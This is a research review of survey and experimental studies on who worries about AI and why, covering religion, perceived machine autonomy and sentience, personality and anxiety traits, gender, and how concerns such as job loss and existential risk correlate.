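Most of this evidence comes from countries with Christian majorities. Comparisons between faiths are mostly small or rely on students, and they don't agree.

*My Boss the Computer* (2021) examined students' views on letting AI manage employees. Buddhists were the least worried and Muslims the most likely to have a negative attitude. Greater religiosity went with more worry among Muslims and Buddhists but slightly less among Christians. These estimates are very uncertain. The one for religious Buddhists was −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the true figure could easily be zero or positive. The paper suggests that Muslims, whom the media often portray negatively, may be more alert to bias in AI. That explanation isn't theological, so it might also apply to nonreligious members of mistreated minorities.

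For *Religion and Emotions Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fel and Kozak (2025) surveyed 2,098 students in Poland and the United Kingdom. Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative. Followers of other religions had somewhat stronger feelings of both kinds, and nonbelievers' feelings varied the most. About two-thirds of the Christians were in Poland, while nearly four-fifths of the students from other religions were in the United Kingdom, so some of the apparent differences between faiths may be differences between countries. The "non-Christian" group was 60% Muslim and included Jehovah's Witnesses, so it reveals little about Eastern religions.

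Other results from students suggest that fear of AI and trust in it can coexist. In *The Relationship between Religiosity Level and Emotional Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), strongly religious Polish students seemed more prone to fear AI than nonreligious or neutral students. Yet *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom were more willing to say they trusted it.

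Countries' average views of AI don't follow religiosity in any simple way either. According to the *Supplemental Information* to Jackson and colleagues' paper, 98% of people in Egypt and Indonesia and 95% in Morocco called religion an important part of their daily lives. These are three of the four countries in the group that Flanders and Nungsari found most likely to call AI good for humanity. The share was 64% in the United States and 25% in Japan, but Fel and Kozak cite a study of 4,049 people in which Americans were less positive than the Japanese about AI robots. So people in both very religious and very secular countries can be more positive about AI than Americans. Income, age and experience with technology also differ between these countries, and any of them could matter more than faith.

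Religious leaders may also influence believers' views on AI, though there is little evidence that they have. Zheng and colleagues note that the Vatican cautioned in 2025 against putting artifacts in God's place, and that Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle. Both statements came too late to explain the greater concern of religious Americans in May 2024. Religious messages about AI haven't always been negative. Fel and Kozak describe a study of Dutch newspapers from 2000 to 2018, which found that Protestant and Catholic periodicals covered AI more favorably than the national press did.

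The pope warned about the kind of advice seeking that was more common among religious Americans in 2025. If Catholics follow his guidance, those who attend Mass every week should now consult chatbots about moral questions less than they did then. Protestants and Catholics who rarely attend Mass should change less.

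## Perceived machine agency and the threat to human distinctiveness

Researchers use the term "human distinctiveness" for the belief that humans have qualities that set them apart from machines and animals. People can hold this belief without thinking that God created humans in his image. A machine that looks or behaves like a person can challenge it. A machine can also frighten people simply by acting without orders.

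### Minds that act and minds that feel

Mind perception is the way people judge what kind of mind, if any, something has. They usually judge agency and experience separately. Agency is the capacity to plan, make choices and act on them, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger and pleasure. A program that trades shares may seem to have plenty of agency and no experience, and a newborn baby the reverse.

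In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note that some studies find only one dimension of mind, while others find three by splitting agency into thinking and planning. Perceived experience usually accounts for most of the variation in how much mind people see in something.

People hold an agent responsible for what it does, and they feel they ought to protect something that can suffer. Seeing agency in AI should therefore make it seem more dangerous, while seeing experience in it should make it seem to deserve better treatment. But Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people were more afraid of an AI that could both think and feel than of one that could do only one of these, so experience may add to fear too.

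### Robots in the 2010s

Psychologists distinguish between realistic threats from another group, which endanger jobs, safety or resources, and symbolic threats, which endanger something intangible, such as a group's values or its sense of being special. A translator who loses her clients to software faces a realistic threat. If readers can't tell a poet's work from a machine's, the threat to him is symbolic, even if he never earned money from poetry.

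In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten applied this thinking to robots. People like their own group to be distinct and often react badly when another group becomes too similar, so the researchers predicted that the most humanlike robots would be the most threatening. In their first study, 182 people saw photographs (collected in 2013) of mechanical robots, humanoids with roughly human bodies, or androids that closely copied real people. Androids raised the most concern about damage to humans and human identity, and mechanical robots the least. The robots' appearance accounted for this pattern, but the amount of mind people attributed to them did not. In the second study, participants also said androids did most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, and this judgment accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids.

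In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed American participants a video of robots performing tasks and presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening, both to jobs, safety and resources (realistic threats) and to human identity. They were also more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain that opposition, but realistic threats were often the stronger factor.

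This is some evidence that people object to autonomous machines more because of what the machines might do to them than because of what the machines imply about human nature. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the robots' autonomy, not the two threats, so they can't be sure how much each threat mattered.

These experiments show what raises worry on average, but not which people worry most. Ferrari and colleagues describe one American study that did compare individuals, and it found that people who saw robots and humans as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth toward them. The study measured discomfort with lifelike robots, so its findings may not extend to AI that most people now encounter as text on a screen.

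*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) extended this research from robots to AI in general. The scale measures perceived threat separately for different functions of AI, because people may react differently to a system that makes recommendations than to one that makes decisions. In all three areas of application tested, perceived threat varied with how much an AI could do and how autonomously it did it.

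### Whether autonomy or sentience is more threatening

Stories about AI often combine autonomy with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults, after three pilot studies with 374 others. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing math. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could not act or feel in these ways.

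The researchers then asked about AI in general, using scales from 1 to 7. They averaged three items to measure perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations, and three to measure support for banning advanced AI, including one on a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

The table shows how far each description moved the average answer, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

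| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested | not significant | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 | not tested | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | not significant | not significant | not significant |

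Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers tested it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, possibly because readers assumed that a sentient AI was also autonomous. People there who read that Corion had feelings rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, although the text didn't mention autonomy. In the last two experiments, everyone also read whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made a clear difference to perceived harm.

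Sentience had the larger average effect across all outcomes combined (0.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for autonomy). That average includes how much mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought people should treat AI, so it isn't a measure of threat.

Even the effect of autonomy on perceived harm was small. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm rose by only about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the fourth and largest experiment, autonomy explained about 0.3% of the differences in perceived harm. This may be partly because people read about one assistant and then judged all AI. A person could find Corion alarming without changing her opinion of chatbots.

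Autonomy also had no clear effect on support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were considerably more likely to support them (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). From those correlations alone, one might expect any increase in perceived harm to raise support for bans. The bans may have seemed irrelevant, since outlawing AI-enhanced humans would do nothing about an assistant that neglects its math. The robots in the 2017 video could disobey people, which may be why they increased opposition to research and Corion did not.

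### Fear of AI in six occupations

Researchers have also studied whether people think AI has the right kind of mind for a particular job. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country. The samples were representative by age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much AI "at its full potential" could have the same traits. Finally, they said how afraid they were of AI in each job.

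For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's rating was at least as high as the job's requirement. The count runs from 0, when AI falls short on every trait, to 8. The table shows the calculation for care workers, using invented ratings from a typical person in each of two imaginary countries.

| Trait | Country A: job needs | Country A: AI could have | Country B: job needs | Country B: AI could have |
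|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 90 | 35 | 75 | 60 |
| Sincere | 88 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Tolerant | 90 | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| Fair | 80 | 70 | 75 | 78 |
| Competent | 85 | 88 | 80 | 82 |
| Determined | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Intelligent | 65 | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| Imaginative | 50 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| **Matches** | | **3** | | **6** |

In Country A, AI meets the requirement only for competence, determination and intelligence, while in Country B it meets the requirement for every trait except warmth and sincerity. Dong and colleagues found that each additional match was associated with about 1 point less fear on a 100-point scale, so the person in Country B should be about 3 points less afraid of an AI care worker.

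The count is crude because it doesn't measure how far AI falls short of each requirement. In Country A, AI misses the requirement for warmth by 55 points and the requirement for imagination by 5, but each counts as one missing trait. The count also predicts only small differences in fear. Moving from no matches to eight would lower fear by about 8 points, which is less than the gap between India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, where average fear was above 64, and Turkey, Japan and China, where it was below 53.

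Among individuals, the number of matches explained only 0.4% of the differences in fear. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job within each country, the figure rose to 40%, but much of that is because people nearly everywhere fear AI more in some jobs than in others. After the researchers accounted for each job's overall level of fear, the number of matches explained 15%. The link was also reversed in China, Japan and Turkey, although a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance.

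The model substantially underestimated fear of AI judges, which ranked first or second for fear in every country. AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17 of the 20. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests the difference arises because people can decide for themselves what to make of a news story but have little choice about a court's ruling. That explanation is untested, but it would mean that people consider how much power a job carries as well as the traits it requires.

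### Too human or not human enough

The job survey and the android studies seem to conflict. The survey implies that people would fear an AI care worker less if it could be warm and sincere, while Ferrari and colleagues found that people feared robots more when the robots looked more human.

Both results can be right if they concern different threats. A daughter choosing care for her father may want a robot that is gentle with him, and one that seems to lack warmth poses a realistic threat to his welfare. She might also be disturbed to learn that he can't tell the robot from a human nurse. Making the robot warmer could then reduce the first worry and increase the second. An experiment could test this by varying a robot's warmth and appearance separately and measuring both threats.

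In the job survey, people's views of how capable AI is in general did not predict their fear, among individuals or across countries. But among people with the same job requirements and the same number of matches, those who thought AI had more potential were slightly more afraid (β = 0.08). This might be because they fear a capable machine, or because some people choose high numbers for every question.

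### Humanlike language

Critics argue that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", misleads the public about what these systems can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online to read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles and answer questions before and afterward. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 participants.

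Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike language. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to the "mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which 97 people read, warned of severe dangers from AI.

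The researchers used Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of humanlike language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI, AI replacing workers and AI's overall impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

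The warnings did change some opinions. People who read them took a more negative view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. This shows that a single reading session can change some answers, so the absence of an effect from humanlike wording is more believable. (Some readers may have worked out what the warnings were meant to do and answered accordingly.)

The results are least informative about losing control, the question most closely related to machine agency. The warnings didn't clearly change people's views on it, and the evidence on humanlike wording was inconclusive for language models alone. Hou and colleagues also point out that years of exposure to such wording might have an effect that one session didn't.

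Corion's autonomy affected people's views because the two descriptions gave it different abilities. In one, it could turn itself on, and in the other it couldn't. In the language experiment, both versions of each article described the same system. People seem to respond more to what an AI can reportedly do than to the verbs a writer uses for it.

### A lasting trait or a reaction to new systems

Perceived agency could help predict who worries about AI, as a personality trait might, if some people consistently see agency in machines and others don't. If everyone's perceptions change with each new product, perceived agency would be more useful for explaining changes in national concern.

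Perceptions of AI change quickly. *From tools to thieves* collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and used language models to score how humanlike and warm each one made AI seem. Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between August 2023 and June 2025. Growing warmth may have offset any alarm at machines that seem more human.

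Pauketat and colleagues also suspect that the news affected their results. Sentience increased support for bans in their second experiment and slightly reduced it in the third, which they ran after ChatGPT's release. But they also made Corion's autonomy less ambiguous in the third experiment, so the news is only one possible explanation.

The average rating of AI's agency can rise while the differences between people stay the same. If everyone's rating went up by 10 points, the people who saw the most agency before would still see the most. Some people readily see minds in things, and psychologists measure this tendency with questions such as whether a tree has a mind of its own. To find out whether this tendency produces lasting differences in worry about AI, researchers would have to follow the same people through several generations of AI systems.

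People's belief that humans are distinctive may outlast any particular opinion about machines, because people can change what they count as distinctive. Ferrari and colleagues cite the argument that once robots can play chess, people stop seeing chess as a typically human skill. After such a change, a machine that once seemed threatening may come to seem ordinary.

### Bias or reasonable inference

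Dong and colleagues describe some fears of AI as legitimate and others as psychological barriers to a useful technology. Their survey can't show which are which, because it recorded what people believed about AI's traits and not whether they were right. Fear of AI judges, for example, is sensible if they would be less fair than human judges, but if they would be fairer, it might keep innocent people in prison.

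One way to tell whether a fear is a bias or an inference is to check whether the feature that causes it affects the danger, and autonomy does. Suppose an assistant makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 actions. If it acts without supervision, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a person reviews each action and catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. The machine needs no malice for this to be true, and giving it feelings would not change the figures. Similarly, participants in the last two Corion experiments saw more harm in AI after reading about autonomy but not after reading about sentience. People who feared the robots that could disregard commands had an even better reason, since a machine that ignores an order to stop is harder to control.

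A humanlike face is a poorer guide to danger because it doesn't show how strong or obedient a robot is, so the greater fear of androids looks more like a bias. But a machine that people mistake for a human could deceive them, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest that androids may seem threatening partly because they could pass as people.

Participants in the Corion experiments may also have generalized too far. After reading about one fictional assistant that took an interest in the wind, they rated AI in general as more harmful. That would be reasonable if they thought the story showed what AI can now do, but not if they assumed that a navigation app or a spam filter shares Corion's independence.

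## Personality, anxiety and pessimism

People who see danger in most things may fear AI for reasons that have little to do with AI itself. Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, called the Big Five. People high in openness are curious and imaginative. Conscientious people are careful and disciplined. Extraverts are outgoing and talkative. Agreeable people are warm, cooperative and trusting. People high in neuroticism are prone to anxiety and other negative emotions.

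Some narrower dispositions may matter more for views on AI risk. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to see situations as threatening. Intolerance of uncertainty is difficulty coping with anything unclear or unpredictable. Dispositional pessimism is a general expectation that things will go badly.

### How a disposition could become fear of AI

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has released an AI model whose abilities it can't fully predict. An anxious reader reacts to even slight signs of threat, so one alarming sentence may be enough to frighten her. (Castelo and Ward proposed a similar sensitivity to explain conservatives' discomfort with AI.) A reader who can't tolerate uncertainty is upset mainly by not knowing what the model will do, even if the odds of harm are low. A pessimist expects most things to end badly, including this release, but may feel calm about it.

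Anxiety should therefore predict people's feelings about AI better than their forecasts. Pessimism should predict gloomy forecasts even among people who feel no fear. Intolerance of uncertainty should matter less when people know what the outcome will be.

### The ATTARI-12 studies

In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) developed ATTARI-12, a questionnaire that measures attitudes from aversion to enthusiasm. They wrote 24 statements and kept 12. Four cover thoughts about AI, four cover feelings and four cover behavior. Half are favorable, such as "I look forward to future AI developments", and half are unfavorable, such as "I am afraid of AI". ATTARI-12 combines the answers into a single score, so it measures overall attitude, not just concern about AI.

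In the first study, 490 Americans from Mechanical Turk completed the scale. They answered its items consistently (alpha was 0.93), and their scores correlated at 0.68 with their attitudes toward robots and 0.60 with their attitudes toward voice assistants. Scores were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with a tendency to give socially desirable answers. In the second study, 150 German students completed the scale twice, about a month apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.80.

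To test whether personality predicts attitudes toward AI, Stein and colleagues recruited another 298 Americans, about two-thirds of them men. The data supported three of the eleven predictions the team had registered in advance. With the other variables held fixed, more agreeable people viewed AI more favorably (β = 0.27), while older people (β = −0.17) and people with a stronger conspiracy mentality (β = −0.22) viewed it less favorably. The full model explained 14% of the variation in attitudes.

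Neuroticism, the trait most obviously connected to fear, made no clear difference. It correlated with attitudes at only −0.07, even without controls. A study of 298 people would miss a true correlation of 0.11 about half the time, so this one can rule out a strong link but not a weak one.

Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people give the makers of a confusing technology the benefit of the doubt, while conspiratorial people distrust them. If so, both results may have more to do with trust than with how easily AI frightens people.

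### Different traits in different samples

Two later surveys were larger. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, analyzed answers collected online from 3,689 people in Japan in March 2025. Talik (2025), in *What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?*, analyzed a December 2023 survey of 922 Poles. A smaller study, *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, covered 253 students in China. The table shows how each trait correlates with favorable attitudes toward AI in these three studies and the American one.

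| Trait | United States (298) | Poland (922) | Japan (3,689) | Chinese medical students (253) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

More neurotic people were slightly less favorable toward AI in every sample, but neuroticism never explained more than 3% of the differences in attitudes. Agreeableness predicted favorable attitudes everywhere except Poland. The results for conscientiousness conflict, and nationality or profession can't easily explain why. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, another study of Chinese medical students, found that the more conscientious students viewed AI's impact on their education more favorably.

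Other recent studies are also inconsistent. *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, by Przyborowska, found that conscientious and extraverted language students had more positive attitudes toward AI. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) found that conscientiousness mattered more among Arab participants and openness more among British participants. Personality had less influence overall than the researchers expected.

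Short questionnaires could make some real links look weaker than they are. The Polish survey measured each Big Five trait with only two questions, and the reliability of these pairs was as low as 0.45. But even if the neuroticism questions were that unreliable, correcting for this would strengthen their correlation with attitudes only from −0.11 to about −0.17.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured negative attitudes, which correlated with neuroticism at 0.14. That result is hard to interpret because people with more negative attitudes also seemed to distrust AI less (−0.37). The researchers may have scored one of those scales in reverse.

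No meta-analysis seems to have combined the findings on personality. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examines how anxious health workers are about AI but not which traits make them anxious.

Intolerance of uncertainty has a somewhat clearer link with fear. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, analyzed a July 2023 survey of 1,849 people in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants rated how afraid they were of things such as "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". Their fear correlated at 0.24 with prospective anxiety (distress about not knowing the future) and at 0.20 with inhibitory anxiety (a tendency to freeze when a situation is unclear). Prospective anxiety explains about 6% of the differences in fear and inhibitory anxiety about 4%, but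 the two overlap too much for these figures to be added together. The participants were 21 years old on average and three-quarters were women, so the results may differ for older people and men.

### What AI anxiety scales measure

The AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019, has 21 statements in four groups: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse or escape from control, and the eeriness of humanlike machines. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) used it to survey 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025. The average answer was about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly toward disagreement.

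A high score doesn't amount to a diagnosis, because the scale has no cutoff above which AI anxiety counts as a problem, and a clinician would want to know whether the anxiety persists and disrupts a person's life. In the German survey, AI anxiety correlated at 0.34 with symptoms of general anxiety, so those symptoms explained only about 12% of the variation in AI anxiety. The correlation with symptoms of depression was almost the same (0.32), which suggests a link with distress in general. Hajek and colleagues note that climate anxiety has a similar correlation with general anxiety (0.31), but that fear of war (0.64) and anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic (0.76) have much stronger ones.

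A person can also score high without thinking that AI is dangerous. Eight of the statements concern learning about AI or keeping up with it, including one about being afraid to read a product's instructions. Someone who dreads new software could therefore get a high score without expecting AI to harm anyone. A low score is possible for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe but enjoys working with it and isn't easily frightened.

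AI anxiety isn't necessarily a lasting trait either. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo, Romano and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a state that varies with circumstances. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 psychiatric review, defines it as fear, anxiety and stress caused by too little understanding of AI or too little control over it. Including a cause in the definition makes it harder to study why people fear AI, since some may fear it because of what they have learned about it.

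### How a negative response style inflates correlations

Some people readily agree with gloomy statements on any subject. This habit alone would make scores for anxiety and fear of AI correlate.

Stein and colleagues found signs of such a habit in their first study. People who agreed with one unfavorable statement about AI agreed with the others more than their overall attitude would predict. This wording effect accounted for about 21% of the variation the 12 items shared.

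A habit of that size could matter a great deal. Suppose that anxiety and fear of AI truly correlate at 0.10, and that 20% of the differences in each score come from the same tendency to endorse negative statements. The observed correlation would be

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.28

Anxiety would then appear to explain about 8% of the differences in fear of AI instead of 1%.

The German results may be partly inflated in the same way. AI anxiety correlated at 0.34 and 0.32 with questionnaires that list symptoms, but at only −0.16 with one made up of positive statements about life satisfaction. This difference may be real, since dissatisfaction is not the same as anxiety. But a habit of choosing high answers would also produce it, by strengthening the correlations with symptoms and weakening the one with satisfaction.

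In a Polish study, trait anxiety had almost no correlation with attitudes toward AI (−0.01). All four statements about AI were favorable, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content could have hidden a real link. The scale also measured attitudes toward AI, not fear of it.

Some studies also measure outcomes that are close to personality itself. *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that asked 281 people in the United Kingdom and 281 in Gulf countries how often they felt positive emotions, meaning and accomplishment when they thought about AI. Neuroticism predicted less favorable answers in both groups, but a person who seldom feels these things would score low on almost any topic. The statistical models explained 31% of the differences in answers in the UK group and 47% in the Gulf group. They also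 included people's confidence in their own AI skills, which was one of the strongest predictors.

Questionnaires that mix favorable and unfavorable statements, as ATTARI-12 does, reduce the bias from people who agree with every statement. They help less with people who dwell on the negative. Researchers could detect that habit by also asking about an unrelated subject, such as a new bus timetable, and checking whether anxious people are as negative about it as they are about AI.

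### Pessimism about oneself and about the country

Talik also measured positive orientation, which combines optimism, self-esteem and life satisfaction. It correlated with favorable attitudes toward AI at 0.15, so it explained about 2.3% of the differences in attitudes, compared with 1.2% for neuroticism. Self-esteem alone had almost no correlation with attitudes (−0.01), so optimism and life satisfaction more likely explain the link.

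A second analysis of the same survey, Talik's (2026) *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, found that each extra point of neuroticism went with a drop of 0.35 points in attitude. Positive orientation accounted for 0.17 points of that drop, or about half, and the sample was too small to distinguish the other half from zero. The paper concludes that positive orientation fully accounts for the link between neuroticism and attitudes, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

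Pessimism about the country or the economy is separate from personality, because a cheerful person can believe her country is in decline. No study seems to have tested whether this kind of pessimism predicts AI concern better than personality does. The closest evidence is research cited by Talik that links concerns about AI to a belief that the world is dangerous.

People's outlook on the country may help explain the rise in Democrats' concern about AI between 2021 and 2025, because it can change quickly, for instance after an election. Personality changes too slowly to easily explain that rise. A fair test would need a carefully chosen outcome, though. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks what AI will do to the country over the next ten years, people who expect national decline may blame AI along with everything else.

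### Gender and age as benchmarks

Comparing a personality effect with demographic effects helps in judging whether it is large. The table shows how much of the variance in AI attitudes or fear each predictor explains by itself, calculated from the published correlations and averages.

| Survey | Strongest psychological predictor | Variance it explains | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreeableness and conspiracy mentality (each) | 4.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
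| Poland | Positive orientation | 2.3% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| Japan | Openness and conscientiousness (each) | 9.1% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| Germany | Symptoms of anxiety | 11.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Four Arab countries | Prospective anxiety | 5.8% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

The comparison favors personality because each study measured several traits and the table shows only the strongest. The German and Arab figures may also be higher because some people tend to answer different questions in the same way, whatever the topic. Neuroticism explained less than gender in Poland but more in Japan.

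Gender is a weak predictor, but its direction is fairly consistent. In most of these surveys, women were less favorable toward AI or more afraid of it. *The impact of career adapt-abilities on AI anxiety among English majors* is an exception, finding no clear gender difference among 444 students. In Japan, women had less positive attitudes than men but not more negative ones.

Age is a less consistent predictor. In the American study, older people viewed AI less favorably. In Germany, AI anxiety was lowest among people in their thirties and forties and highest among those over 60. Yet in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, young Americans were more likely than older ones to expect AI to harm the country. Differences in the surveys' questions may explain part of this conflict, since the German scale asks about learning to use AI, which older people may find harder.

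### Why women are warier of AI

In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a ten-point scale, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*. The researchers also measured people's willingness to take risks with questions about lotteries. Women's greater aversion to risk and greater exposure to disruption from AI helped explain the gap, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*.

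Women were more skeptical than men about AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain, according to Northeastern University (2026). This fits discomfort with uncertainty better than general pessimism, since a pessimist would probably doubt a promised gain too. But the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues showed that risk aversion doesn't always go with opposition to AI.

Russo and colleagues instead argue that parents, teachers and stereotypes steer girls away from technology, which leaves women less familiar with AI and less comfortable with it. Among the 335 Italian adults they surveyed, gender explained 13% of the differences in how much people thought they knew about AI, 7% of those in positive attitudes and 4% of those in AI anxiety. Men's attitudes were also more closely tied to their anxiety than women's were. Among people with little AI anxiety, men were more positive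 than women, but very anxious men and women had similar views. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 30, so the gaps may differ in the wider population.

Hajek and colleagues propose that women worry more in general, and point out that German women also report more anxiety about dementia, war and the climate. But in Poland, gender still predicted attitudes (β = 0.19) after Talik controlled for neuroticism, trait anxiety and positive orientation. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults and found that women were more afraid of machines rebelling, but men were more afraid of machines taking jobs. A general tendency to worry can't easily explain that difference either.

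## Whether present harms and catastrophic risk worry the same people

People may have one general worry about AI that affects their answers to every question about it. Someone with this worry would fear for her job, her privacy and the survival of humanity, and the same traits would predict all three fears. Or people may have separate worries with separate causes. A warehouse worker might fear losing his job to a robot but find talk of extinction silly, while an engineer with a secure job might fear extinction most.

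Researchers test these hypotheses in three main ways. The simplest is to check how strongly the worries correlate. They also use factor analysis to look for a small number of unmeasured influences that could explain those correlations, and latent class analysis to group people who give similar patterns of answers.

If people have one general worry about AI, their answers about different dangers should all correlate about equally, a single factor should account for those correlations, and groups of respondents should differ only in how worried they are. If people have separate worries, the answers should form clusters, and at least one group should be very worried about one danger and calm about another. These methods show which worries go together but not what causes them, so to learn about causes, researchers also have to check whether different traits predict different worries.

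### Four dangers in one score

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that military AI can escalate conflicts by accident, and that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. The researchers averaged the four answers into one score for perceived risk.

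Cronbach's alpha for the four items was 0.82 in the United States and 0.81 in the United Kingdom. Alpha depends on the number of items (k) and their average correlation (r), so it's possible to work backward from one to the other:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

r = 0.82 / (4 − 3 × 0.82) ≈ 0.53

A typical pair of these worries therefore correlates at about 0.53, so one worry accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. People who expect mass unemployment also tend to think AI could threaten humanity.

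But the average correlation doesn't show whether the items form clusters. Suppose the items on jobs and the military correlated at 0.80, as did the items on control and existence, and every other pair correlated at 0.40. The average would still be 0.53 and alpha would still be 0.82, even though people had two distinct worries. The average may also be too high, because agreeing with any item counts as seeing more risk, and some people agree with almost any statement.

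A correlation of 0.53 also leaves plenty of room for separate causes. A trait could still correlate at 0.30 with fear for humanity's existence and at zero with fear of unemployment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't test predictors of each item because they wanted the score to study reactions to the idea of a chatbot campaigning for a political cause. People who saw more risk in AI reacted worse, but the combined score can't show which of the four worries was responsible.

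### Sixteen concerns

The Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025 covered many more worries. In it, 403 Americans read definitions of 16 concerns in random order and rated their concern about each from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. The table ranks the concerns by average rating and lists every trait that correlated with a concern at more than 0.15 in either direction.

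| Rank | Concern | Who was more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | no clear pattern |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | no clear pattern |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | no clear pattern |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | no clear pattern |
| 5 | Concentration of power | no clear pattern |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | spiritual people (0.25), women (0.17) |
| 7 | Handing over more and more control to AI | no clear pattern |
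| 8 | Ideological bias | no clear pattern |
| 9 | Plagiarism | no clear pattern |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | less conservative people (0.16) |
| 11 | Inequality | less conservative people (0.22), women (0.17) |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | no clear pattern |
| 13 | Superintelligence | spiritual people (0.20) |
| 14 | Low-quality content | no clear pattern |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | spiritual people (0.21), religious people (0.19) |
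| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | spiritual people (0.16), religious people (0.16) |

Many concerns with neighboring ranks were too close to tell apart, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12. The suffering of AI systems was clearly last and was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

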